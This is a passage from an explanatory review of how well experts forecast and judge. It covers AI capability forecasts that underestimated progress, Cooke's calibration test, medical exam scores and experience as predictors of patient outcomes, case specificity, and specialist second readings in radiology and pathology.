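The results also don't help much in deciding whom to trust about the distant future. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100.

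### How far AI experts disagree, and how far they were wrong

In a larger survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 339 experts from industry, universities and policy forecast AI's capabilities and effects. For many questions, each expert gave a range of values rather than a single number. The experts' stated uncertainty about their own answers accounted for 49% of the total variation in these forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other 51%.

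The variance of all the experts' forecasts combined is about twice the variance of a typical expert's own forecast, so a range for the whole panel should be roughly 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Anyone who consults a single expert will therefore underestimate how uncertain the field is. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that individual experts are overconfident, because people with different information can disagree and still be well calibrated. But these experts could read much the same published evidence, so at least some of them were probably too sure of their interpretation.

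One question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave this more than an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a September 2026 AI solution to one of the problems. If that solution counts, the first group's Brier scores on this question will be below 0.08, and the second group's will be above 0.98.

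Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The errors were sometimes very large:

- **Unsolved mathematics.** In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems. Their median answer was about 2054.
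- **Difficult mathematics questions.** The median expert in the panel expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, by 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.
- **Difficult programming tasks.** In late 2025, the panel's median expert forecast a top score of 14% on the hardest part of a coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

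These misses are not independent tests of the experts' judgment. If AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, just as one surprise election result can make dozens of political forecasts wrong. Todd attributes many of his own misses to doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. That doubt may have been reasonable at the time. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

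Still, the experts' errors on AI capabilities mostly went in the same direction, so asking more experts would not have corrected them. An organisation that relied on the typical expert to decide when it would need stronger oversight of AI would have planned for it too late.

### Confidence in different professions

Weather forecasters are the usual example of a well-calibrated profession. Tetlock and colleagues write that the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. Researchers have found much larger gaps between confidence and results among doctors, lawyers and finance executives.

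Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, asked 118 physicians to diagnose patients from written descriptions. The physicians were right about 55% of the time on the two easier cases and 6% of the time on the two harder ones, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Their confidence was a poor guide to which cases they were likely to get wrong. The small drop is better evidence of this than the gap between confidence and accuracy at either level of difficulty, because a score of 7.2 out of 10 isn't necessarily a claim to be right 72% of the time.

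In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 US lawyers to name the minimum result they hoped for in a case set for trial and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and more experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons why they might fail didn't reduce their overconfidence.

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, for ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the US stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell within only 36% of the ranges. If returns follow a bell curve centred on the executives' best guesses, the ranges were about a third as wide as they should have been. The study has more than 13,000 forecasts, but they cover just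 ten years of returns, and a single crash can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. This makes the 36% figure less certain than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

### What quick feedback does

Feedback probably explains part of the difference between these professions. A weather forecaster who says there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and then makes another forecast. Suppose it rains on only 70% of the days when the forecaster says 90%. Over 20 such forecasts, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least five days will be dry. If the forecaster were well calibrated, that chance would be only 4%. Within weeks or months, the forecaster has good reason to be less confident.

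A lawyer may wait years for 20 cases to finish, and a doctor may never learn that a patient got a different diagnosis elsewhere. Vague forecasts make it even harder for experts to learn from experience. Tetlock and colleagues observe that a forecast that something "might happen" can't clearly be wrong, and that experts whose forecasts do turn out wrong often argue that the event almost happened or will happen later.

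Feedback should improve calibration more easily than discrimination. A forecaster who learns that only 70% of the events they rate as 90% likely happen can start saying 70% instead. Learning to tell which of those events won't happen requires better information or a better understanding of the subject.

Comparing professions can't prove that feedback improves forecasts, since weather forecasters also have excellent computer models. But the Good Judgment Project's experiment showed that people can learn to forecast better. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in probability, in which they learned to watch for overconfidence and to start from how often similar events had happened. The training improved both calibration and discrimination, and the benefits lasted the whole forecasting year.

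### Cooke's test of experts' ranges

Engineers and policymakers often need numbers that nobody can yet measure, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt, so they ask experts to estimate them. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method for checking whether the experts' stated uncertainty is justified. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe this method, called the classical model, in *Expert Elicitation*.

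Along with the questions the study is meant to answer, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to these or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, for example, researchers asked about the weight of fish commercial boats landed in 2006, before the government had published the figure.

For each question, the expert gives three numbers:

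1. a low value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below it
2. a middle value, with a 50% chance that the truth is below it
3. a high value, with a 95% chance that the truth is below it

The low and high values form a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. The analysts then calculate the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

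| True values outside the range, out of ten | Probability of at least this many if the expert's ranges are right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.002 |

The full test also checks the middle values. An expert whose ten ranges all contained the true values would still do badly if every true value was above the expert's middle value, because about half should have been below it. The test produces a probability, called the expert's "statistical accuracy" score, and a score under 0.05 conventionally counts as a failure.

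Colson and Cooke applied the test to 320 experts in 33 studies, on subjects such as volcanoes, infectious disease and airport safety. Only 87 experts (27%) passed by scoring above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In roughly a fifth of the studies, no expert passed. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) is an update that covers 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts (26%) passed.

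Experts in the same study often had very different scores. The nine experts in the Great Lakes study were all well qualified, but their scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. These scores exaggerate the differences in ability, because a few extra misses can cut a score to a tiny fraction. Even so, the differences were not just luck, because good answers were concentrated in certain experts. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. If all the experts were equally good, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Chance would produce only two or three such studies.

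### What failing the test means

Nobody should take the ranges of an expert who fails the test at face value. The failure is unlikely to be bad luck, since at most about 5% of well-calibrated experts should fail. The test also lets some overconfident experts pass. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has about a 65% chance of missing three or fewer questions out of ten, so they could easily pass if their middle values were sound. Many of the experts who failed were probably worse calibrated than that.

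But failing doesn't show that an expert's best estimates are poor. An expert whose best estimates are nearly always close to the truth will still fail if the ranges around them are too narrow. In the Great Lakes study, the final estimates relied on only the two experts with good scores. The median estimates of the damage were similar to those from weighting all nine experts equally, and the main difference was that the ranges were narrower.

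An expert can also pass by giving ranges too wide to be of much help. For example, an expert who estimates that between 3% and 90% of a population has been exposed to a hazard will rarely be wrong, but has said almost nothing. Colson and Cooke therefore also score how informative the ranges are, and multiply the two scores together. Analysts can then give more weight to experts with higher combined scores.

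The test may be too harsh when the calibration questions are closely related. If several depend on the same fishing season, one unusual season could put the true answers outside several of an expert's ranges at once, and the test would count each miss as separate evidence. The test also requires experts to express uncertainty in percentiles, which few do in their normal work. A vet who fails may still reliably choose the right treatment for a sick sheep. So the 27% is best read as the share of experts whose stated uncertainty can be trusted on this kind of task, not the share who are competent at their jobs.

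## Do degrees, exam scores and years of practice predict accuracy?

Few employers test their experts as Cooke did. They usually rely on degrees, exam results and years of practice, which are much easier to check. A credential might separate experts from outsiders, an exam score might show which credentialed experts are better, and practice might add skill that neither reflects. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can link doctors' records to what later happened to their patients.

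### Experts and outsiders

Researchers can't directly test how much a basic medical credential improves judgment, because letting untrained people treat patients would be unethical. They can run this test in political forecasting, where anyone can make a forecast. Tetlock's experts did barely better, if at all, than well-informed outsiders.

Amateurs may do unusually well at political forecasting because much of the relevant information is in the news, but a well-informed amateur probably couldn't classify a skin biopsy.

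Some medical studies compare doctors who hold an extra credential with doctors who don't. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) describes a survey of 1,211 doctors in which specialists knew more than generalists about which heart attack treatments save lives. The evidence is less consistent for board certification, which US doctors can earn in addition to a licence. In *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in adult medicine, cites studies in which heart attack and heart failure patients died less often if their doctor was certified.

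*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covers 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. Patients of certified doctors had about 13% lower odds of dying in hospital than patients of uncertified doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison held licensing exam scores constant, which may have hidden part of the benefit of certification. Patients of doctors who trained at foreign medical schools had 17% lower odds of death than patients of US graduates, a statistically significant difference.

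### Exam scores and supervisors' ratings

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examines whether doctors' results at the end of training predict how their patients fare. It covers 6,898 new hospitalists, who specialise in treating hospital patients, and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients.

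Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days of going home. Within 30 days, they were 3.5% less likely to die, and their readmission rate was not significantly different.

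Supervisors' ratings, by contrast, predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of low-rated ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval runs from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so patients of highly rated doctors may be slightly less likely to die, but the difference is probably smaller than the one between doctors with high and low exam scores. Even supervisors' ratings of medical knowledge, which the exam also measures, predicted none of the outcomes.

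The ratings do have some value, though. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) followed 1,349 doctors into their first year of independent work. Those whose supervisors had rated them highly for professionalism and communication got better ratings from patients for behavior and communication. Supervisors may be better at judging how a doctor treats people than how often the doctor is right.

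Exams taken later in a career give similar results. Since 2022, ABIM has let certified doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every quarter instead of taking a long exam every ten years. ABIM (2025) reports that in a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays, patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter had 8% fewer deaths within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer per 1,000 patients.

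The middle of the ranking is more informative. *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a critical article about the study in Sensible Medicine, gives the results for each quarter of the doctors.

| Quarter of test scores | Deaths within seven days per 1,000 patients, compared with the bottom quarter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4.1 fewer | 0.5 to 7.7 fewer |
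| Two middle quarters | 3.8 and 3.9 fewer | 0.6 to 7.1 fewer for each |

Results were nearly the same across the top three quarters of doctors. If these estimates are right and the doctors caused the difference, a hospital that stopped using the bottom quarter would prevent about one death per 1,000 patients. Keeping only the top quarter would exclude another half of the doctors and prevent hardly any more deaths. The intervals are wide enough that the upper quarters could really differ, but so far the test looks more useful for identifying weak doctors than for ranking the rest.

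Unnecessary tests reflect a doctor's judgment more directly than deaths do, since very sick patients can die despite excellent care. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 general internists and nearly 900,000 patients. It looked at tests and treatments of little value, such as prostate cancer screening for men aged 75 or over. Over a year, 31.0% of patients whose doctor was in the bottom quarter for knowledge received at least one, compared with 28.6% of patients whose doctor was in the top quarter. The gap is in the expected direction but small.

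### What a score reveals about one doctor

In Gray and colleagues' data, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% relative difference means roughly 33 or 34 deaths per 1,000 patients for doctors in the top quarter and 36 or 37 for those in the bottom quarter.

The average doctor in the study treated only 66 of these patients. Suppose one doctor has the top quarter's average death rate, another has the bottom quarter's, and each treats 66 patients. The first doctor would have fewer deaths than the second only 44% of the time, the same number 19% of the time, and more 37% of the time. A hospital would need more than 60,000 patients per doctor to have a good chance of telling the two apart by their patients' deaths. At 200 patients a year, that would take about 300 years.

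That calculation assumes each doctor is typical of their quarter, but doctors with similar scores also differ from one another. In Abulela and colleagues' model, the variance between doctors in the log odds of death was 0.19, and adding licensing exam scores left it at 0.19. A score one standard deviation higher lowered the log odds by about 0.07, so scores account for about 0.07² = 0.005 of that 0.19, or less than 3%. This implies a correlation of about 0.16 between a doctor's score and results. If both follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen doctor from the top quarter of scores would actually be better than one from the bottom quarter about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

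The true correlation could be higher, for two reasons. First, some of the variance between doctors may come from differences in how sick their patients were. In *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients*, Goodwin, Lin and colleagues (2012) adjusted for such differences and found very little variation in 30-day death rates among 1,099 Texas hospitalists. If doctors differ less than Abulela and colleagues estimated, the exam explains a larger share of the differences. Second, the data exclude people who failed the licensing exams and so never became doctors. An exam can be good at keeping out the least competent applicants even if it does a poor job of ranking those who pass.

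### Objections to the exam studies

The organisations that set the exams also produced most of this research. Gray and Vandergrift work for ABIM, as do three of the 2025 study's four authors, according to Sensible Medicine. Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the licensing exam data. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a blog post about an earlier study of the same Pennsylvania patients, points out that nobody else holds every doctor's scores, so outsiders can't repeat the work. It compares this with an experiment in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on football referees and got 29 different answers. Even honest researchers have a lot of room to find the result they hope for.

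Both critics doubt that much can be learned about one doctor from a patient's death, because hospital patients also depend on nurses, radiologists and other specialists. This is a serious problem for judging individual doctors, but it is less damaging to the average result. Crediting patients to the wrong doctor at random should make strong and weak doctors look more alike, and would not easily create a difference between them.

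Confounding is harder to dismiss. The Sheriff of Sodium argues that high scores help young doctors get into better training programmes and jobs, which could be why their patients do better. Gray and colleagues compare doctors within the same hospital, which accounts for differences in jobs but not in training. Employers can still use scores to identify better doctors even if the scores only reflect good training, but in that case studying for the exam may not save lives.

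The same distinction applies to Sensible Medicine's complaint about timing. The 2025 study linked test scores to deaths in the two years *before* the doctors began the test, so the test can't have caused the difference. But a doctor's knowledge probably doesn't change much in two years, so a later score can still be a reasonable measure of what the doctor knew earlier. The article also seems to go too far in calling the 0.4-point difference in death rates "pure noise", because the 2024 study found about the same relative difference with a much lower probability of a chance result. Bias shared by both studies is a more likely problem than luck.

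### Years of practice

Reviews of whether doctors improve with experience have reached very different conclusions. Choudhry and colleagues collected 62 evaluations from 59 articles published up to 2004. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers 63 evaluations from the following 16 years.

| Result with more years in practice | Up to 2004 | 2004–2020 |
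|---|---|---|
| Better on some or all measures | 3% | 43% |
| No association | 21% | 35% |
| Worse on some or all measures | 73% | 22% |
| Better at first, then worse | 3% | Not reported separately |

The two reviews may differ partly because their studies measured different things. In the older review, 55 of the 62 evaluations tested knowledge or whether doctors followed current guidelines. Younger doctors did better on all 12 knowledge tests, but three of those tests were about HIV and took place between 1987 and 1991, and most older doctors had trained before the disease was known. Only seven evaluations looked at patients' health, and three of those found no association with experience. In the newer review, the clearest benefit of experience was in safety, particularly in surgery.

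Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 17 studies and more than seven million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though the differences in deaths from operations were inconsistent and often not significant. In non-surgical care, patients of younger doctors seemed to do better, but only three of the studies covered such care. Heybati and colleagues judged all 17 studies to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

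Both table columns count studies, which gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, so neither column is an estimate of how much experience matters. Choudhry and colleagues also warn that researchers may have left out results for age or experience when they found no association.

### Why older doctors may do worse

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) is one of the best single studies. It covers 736,537 hospital stays and 18,854 hospitalists. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days if their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over. If age itself caused the gap, there would be one extra death for every 77 patients the older group treated.

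Three explanations are possible:

- **Outdated training.** Doctors may keep using what they learned in their twenties. In the survey of heart attack treatment, those under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in one that trials had discredited.
- **Cohort effects.** Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many older hospitalists began as primary care doctors. Today's younger hospitalists, who had different training, may not get worse as they age.
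- **Patient mix.** Older doctors may treat sicker patients. This is unlikely to explain much of Tsugawa and colleagues' result, because hospitalists work in shifts and usually take whoever arrives. The patients of older and younger doctors were similar in age, illnesses and other recorded characteristics.

Comparing older and younger doctors at one time can't separate the first two causes. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* adds that, over the same years, memory may decline with age, experience can help or harm, and doctors who specialise may lose broader skills. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow the same doctors for decades, and medicine would change in the meantime. An employer needs to know the cause to predict how a 35-year-old doctor will perform at 60, but not to choose between doctors today.

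The number of patients a doctor treats seems to matter more than age. Among hospitalists with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each extra decade of age went with 19% higher odds of a patient's death. The increase was 6% for those with about 90 to 200 admissions and not significant for those with more than 200. Regular practice may keep skills up to date, but Tsugawa and colleagues point out that doctors whose skills are declining may cut their caseloads, or have colleagues who encourage them to.

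### When practice builds skill

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, proposed that experience produces skill under two conditions. The work must be regular enough that the available clues predict what will happen, and the expert must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. By their account, medicine and firefighting are fairly regular, while political events are nearly unpredictable over the long term.

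This helps explain why Tetlock's experts forecast so poorly despite their experience, and why more experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than less experienced ones. Years of experience also didn't predict which bail judges were strong or which programmers would find security flaws.

Surgeons get much better feedback because a patient may bleed during the operation or develop an infection within days. This fits the reviews' finding that experience helps most in surgery. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* describes research in which surgeons' results improved with years of practice and number of operations, then levelled off. In one study of thyroid surgery, surgeons with more than 20 years' experience had more complications.

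The number of similar cases an expert has handled is a clearer guide to accuracy than years of practice. *Association of mortality and physician experience in prehospital anaesthesia* followed doctors who were new to Finland's emergency helicopters, where they anaesthetise critically ill patients before they reach hospital. Among 1,638 patients, 38% died within 30 days when the doctor had done the fewest of these procedures, compared with 26% when the doctor had done the most. After adjusting for differences between patients, those treated by the most experienced group had 41% lower odds of death, with a plausible range of 6% to 62%. The doctors were already qualified to practise medicine when they joined, so their credentials didn't make up for a lack of practice at this task. The pathologists who read the most breast biopsies also matched the expert panel more often, but they may have been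 better to begin with.

Experience can also change an expert's threshold rather than their skill. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, doctors who had led research projects were better at recognising when a summary of a medical study exaggerated its findings, but they were also too critical of sound summaries.

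## Does an expert's accuracy carry over to other cases and specialties?

The helicopter doctors in Finland had better results once they had handled many similar patients. Anyone who tests experts needs to know how similar cases must be for accuracy to carry over. An employer who scores a heart specialist on ten patients wants to know how that doctor will do on the eleventh, and perhaps on a patient with lung disease.

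### From one case to the next

In the 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University studied how doctors solve clinical problems, looking for a general ability that good doctors have and weak ones lack. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) that a doctor's success on one problem barely predicted success on the next, with correlations between problems of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Researchers call this unevenness case specificity. Experts and novices reasoned in much the same way, although the experts thought of better hypotheses sooner.

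Short tests are unreliable when doctors' accuracy on one case is only weakly correlated with their accuracy on another. If the correlation between any two cases is 0.2, scores on two different five-case tests will have a correlation of about 0.56. A doctor who comes first on one test could easily finish in the middle on the other.

*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) examined whether uneven performance comes from differences between cases. It analysed three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions about each patient. If students knew some conditions well and others badly, they should have done consistently well or badly on questions about the same patient. But about 80% of the variation that made scores unreliable came from differences between questions within a case.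 Even with about 35 cases each, two such exams had an expected correlation of only 0.54 to 0.58 between their scores, so they would rank students quite differently.

A 1985 experiment supports the same conclusion. Trainee doctors saw the same case twice, with a different actor playing the patient each time. Whether their first diagnosis was correct barely predicted whether their second was (kappa 0.12).

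### How much of the unevenness is luck

Some doctors could still be better diagnosticians overall despite these results, because a single right or wrong answer is a very noisy measure of skill. Suppose half the doctors in a group are right on 80% of cases of every kind, and the other half are right on 60%. Their skill carries over perfectly, yet the correlation between their results on any two cases is only about 0.05. Kreiter and Bergus similarly point out in *Case Specificity* that measures of clinical skill contain a lot of error, and that psychologists have used this error to draw conclusions about how doctors reason.

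A better test is whether doing well on one question predicts doing well on similar questions more than on dissimilar ones. In 2005 and 2006, 247 Belgian doctors training as general practitioners answered 159 questions on 50 topics from four areas of medicine, including chest disease and skin disease. The published variances imply a correlation of about 0.04 between scores on two questions from different areas and about 0.11 between scores on two questions on the same topic.

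They also show that about 30% of the lasting differences between trainees on a given topic extended to all four areas, while about 60% applied only to that topic. The 60% figure may be too high, because questions on the same topic shared a list of possible answers, and a trainee who misunderstood the list could get several wrong. But researchers found a similar pattern in another clinical exam, where the content of particular cases explained 43% to 54% of the variation and transferable skills explained 13% to 16%.

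General skill therefore exists, but it's the smaller part. The evidence comes from students and trainees, though, and experienced doctors may differ.

### When specialists reread other doctors' scans

Hospitals often ask a subspecialist, such as a radiologist who mainly reads brain scans, to reread the images of patients who come from elsewhere. These rereadings show how well other radiologists read images in the subspecialist's area. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies of second readings, in which the rate of significant disagreement ranged from 0.4% to 22%.

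| Images | Second reader | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Brain and nerve scans from the same institution | Another neuroradiologist | 2% |
| Brain and nerve scans, second opinions on outside reports | Neuroradiologist | 7.7% |
| Emergency CT scans of the head | Neuroradiologist | 0.4% |
| Children's scans referred to a children's hospital | Children's radiologist | 22% |
| X-rays of children's arms and legs | Children's radiologist | 2.7% |

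Patients who move to a specialist hospital tend to have more complicated illnesses, so the differences in the first two rows may not be due to specialising alone. A study of body scans that non-specialists had read after hours offers a fairer comparison. Radiologists who worked mainly in abdominal imaging found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the reports they checked, compared with 2.0% for radiologists who did abdominal imaging as a secondary role. That difference alone doesn't show that the more specialised radiologists' changes were right.

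### How the choice of cases inflates the figure

The clearest evidence on selection comes from the French Lymphopath network, which since 2010 has encouraged pathologists to send every new or suspected lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, to an expert centre. *Impact of Expert Pathologic Review of Lymphoma Diagnosis* (Laurent, Baron and colleagues, 2017) compared the original and expert diagnoses of 31,910 patients. The experts changed 19.7% of all diagnoses, and changed 17.4% of all diagnoses in a way that could affect treatment.

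That average combines two very different groups of cases. The experts changed 5.1% of the diagnoses that the first pathologist had signed off on, and 41.5% of the provisional diagnoses sent with a request for help. A study that included only requests for help would have made general pathologists look about eight times as error-prone as they were on the cases they felt able to sign off on.

In 2,154 of the 5,317 changes to provisional diagnoses, the first pathologist had recognised a lymphoma but hadn't named the type, so the experts were adding detail rather than correcting a wrong answer. The experts also had unlimited access to special stains and genetic tests that many ordinary laboratories lack, so some of their advantage came from equipment.

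The rate at which second readings of scans disagree with the first similarly varies between hospitals. Radiology Business' *51% of patients seeking second-opinion review from breast imaging specialists* reports that half the patients who sought a second opinion at a cancer centre received a significantly different interpretation. Radiology Business' *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports* gives a rate of 12% (669 of 5,834 rereadings) at a hospital that routinely rereads the advanced scans of every emergency transfer. Crone, VanZant and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*, found disagreement in 24.9% of 301 scans and X-rays of transferred trauma patients, but only 8.6% of the rereadings changed treatment or led to further tests. They warn that transferred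 patients are often more severely injured. Differences in patients' illnesses and in what counts as a disagreement probably explain part of the gap between these hospitals.

### How often the specialist proves right

When two readers interpret a medical image differently, surgery, a biopsy or later illness sometimes shows which one was right. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Madden Yee, 2018) reports on a meta-analysis of 12,676 rereadings in 29 studies. The second reader disagreed with the first 32.2% of the time and was right in 90.5% of the disagreements.

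Individual studies give similar figures. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* cites three studies in which the second reader was right in 83%, 84% and 94% of disputed cases. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, tissue removed in surgery confirmed 93% of the second opinions on head and neck cancers.

If the meta-analysis's 90.5% applies to all the disagreements, and one reader was right each time, the first readers were wrong in at least 29% of cases and the second readers in at least 3%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the patients were seldom typical and because doctors operate mainly when they already suspect serious disease. Surgery is therefore better at confirming a specialist's suspicion than at revealing a disease the specialist missed. Geijer and Geijer add that in studies of subspecialists, the second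 reading itself often served as the reference answer, so the specialist was automatically counted as right.

Errors can also go unnoticed when a second reader knows the first reader's answer and is too quick to accept it. Crone and colleagues quote figures from a review of CT scans in which second readers who had seen the original report found major discrepancies 2.0% of the time, compared with 12.1% for those who hadn't. Different kinds of cases may explain some of that difference.

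### Is the fall steep or gradual?

In the lymphoma data, the first pathologists' agreement with the experts falls gradually from common, familiar diseases to unusual ones.

| Experts' diagnosis | Patients | First pathologist had the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Hodgkin lymphoma | 4,010 | 93.3% |
| Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma | 9,618 | 83.8% |
| Mantle cell lymphoma | 1,310 | 73.5% |
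| Angioimmunoblastic T-cell lymphoma | 624 | 68.7% |
| Nodal marginal zone lymphoma | 530 | 59.2% |
| Anaplastic large cell lymphoma, ALK-positive | 158 | 82.3% |
| Anaplastic large cell lymphoma, ALK-negative | 146 | 47.2% |

The last two rows show that rarity isn't the whole explanation. The two diseases are about equally rare, but a stain for a single protein, ALK, identifies the first. The second has no test that clear, so pathologists must rely more on judgment, and they agreed with the experts less than half the time.

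On some tasks, experts are almost as accurate outside their specialty as within it. Geijer and Geijer describe a study of 485,661 chest X-rays in which chest specialists and other radiologists had about the same overall rate of wrong diagnoses, although the others missed more findings that seemed obvious. All radiologists learn to read chest X-rays, and many read them every week. By contrast, when doctors classified small spots in the lungs of patients with bowel cancer, a chest specialist's sensitivity was 92% and the original readers' was 74%.

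General skill can also transfer when outsiders can easily get the relevant information, which is probably why the superforecasters matched specialists in the specialists' own fields.

### Scientists outside their own field

GPQA, a set of science questions, gives a more controlled comparison. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built it to test AI models, but they also tested people. Experts who had a doctorate or were studying for one wrote difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered the questions and suggested improvements. Then people with similar qualifications in other fields tried to answer them. These outsiders could search the web freely but not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.

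Experts answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The outsiders had doctorates, a search engine and plenty of time, but they got only 34% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If people who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the outsiders worked out about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

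Accuracy falls much more steeply here than in the lymphoma data, partly because of the test's design. The question writers earned bonuses when experts in the field answered correctly and outsiders didn't, so they had good reason to avoid questions whose answers a clever outsider could look up. The results therefore show how far accuracy can fall outside a field, but not how far it falls on ordinary work. The experts' 65% also depends on the answer key, which may contain errors.

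### Do experts notice when they are out of their depth?

A fall in accuracy does less harm if experts recognise it and ask for help. The lymphoma pathologists often did, sending 40% of their cases as provisional. Those cases included 85% of the diagnoses that the reviewing experts changed, or 79% if we exclude lymphomas whose type the first pathologist hadn't named. But 13% of the changes that could affect treatment (709 of 5,553) were to diagnoses that the pathologist had signed off.

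Pathologists were less good at spotting doubtful diagnoses of sarcomas, which are rare cancers of tissue such as muscle and fat. In a study of 1,463 patients in France and Italy, they asked for a second opinion on 39% of cases, but those included only 52% of the diagnoses that experts later changed and 59% of the most serious disagreements, such as whether a tumour was cancerous. The breast pathologists in the US experiment were about as bad at flagging their doubtful readings.

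In the sarcoma cases where pathologists hadn't asked for help, more than half of the disagreements concerned only the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is. The first pathologist had often left the grade out rather than got it wrong, which makes the result somewhat less worrying. Still, an employer who relies on experts to flag their own doubtful cases should expect to miss a substantial share of the errors.

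Experts may find it especially hard to notice their limits in a neighbouring specialty. In *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations*, Hoeksema, Hayatghaibi and colleagues (2025) studied 358 scans of children that used a small amount of radioactive material to reveal disease. Radiologists who specialised in both children and this kind of scan made meaningful changes to 17% of the original readings. In 12 cases they found disease where the first reader had found none, and in another 12 they ruled out or downgraded what the first reader had found.

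Most of the doctors whose readings the reviewers changed were specialists too. Of the 50 whose specialty Hoeksema and colleagues could identify, 28 specialised in nuclear medicine, 11 in children's radiology, and 6 were general radiologists. These figures don't prove that specialists in neighbouring fields make more mistakes than generalists, because the researchers didn't record who had read the unchanged scans. They also had no later outcomes to check which reading was right, and their reviewers agreed only moderately on which changes were meaningful (kappa 0.48).

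## Do experts judge differently when tired, rushed or asked again?

Experts don't always give the same answer when they see the same case twice, even within their own specialty. Researchers can measure how often the answers change by showing experts a case again after they have had time to forget it.

### The same slide twice

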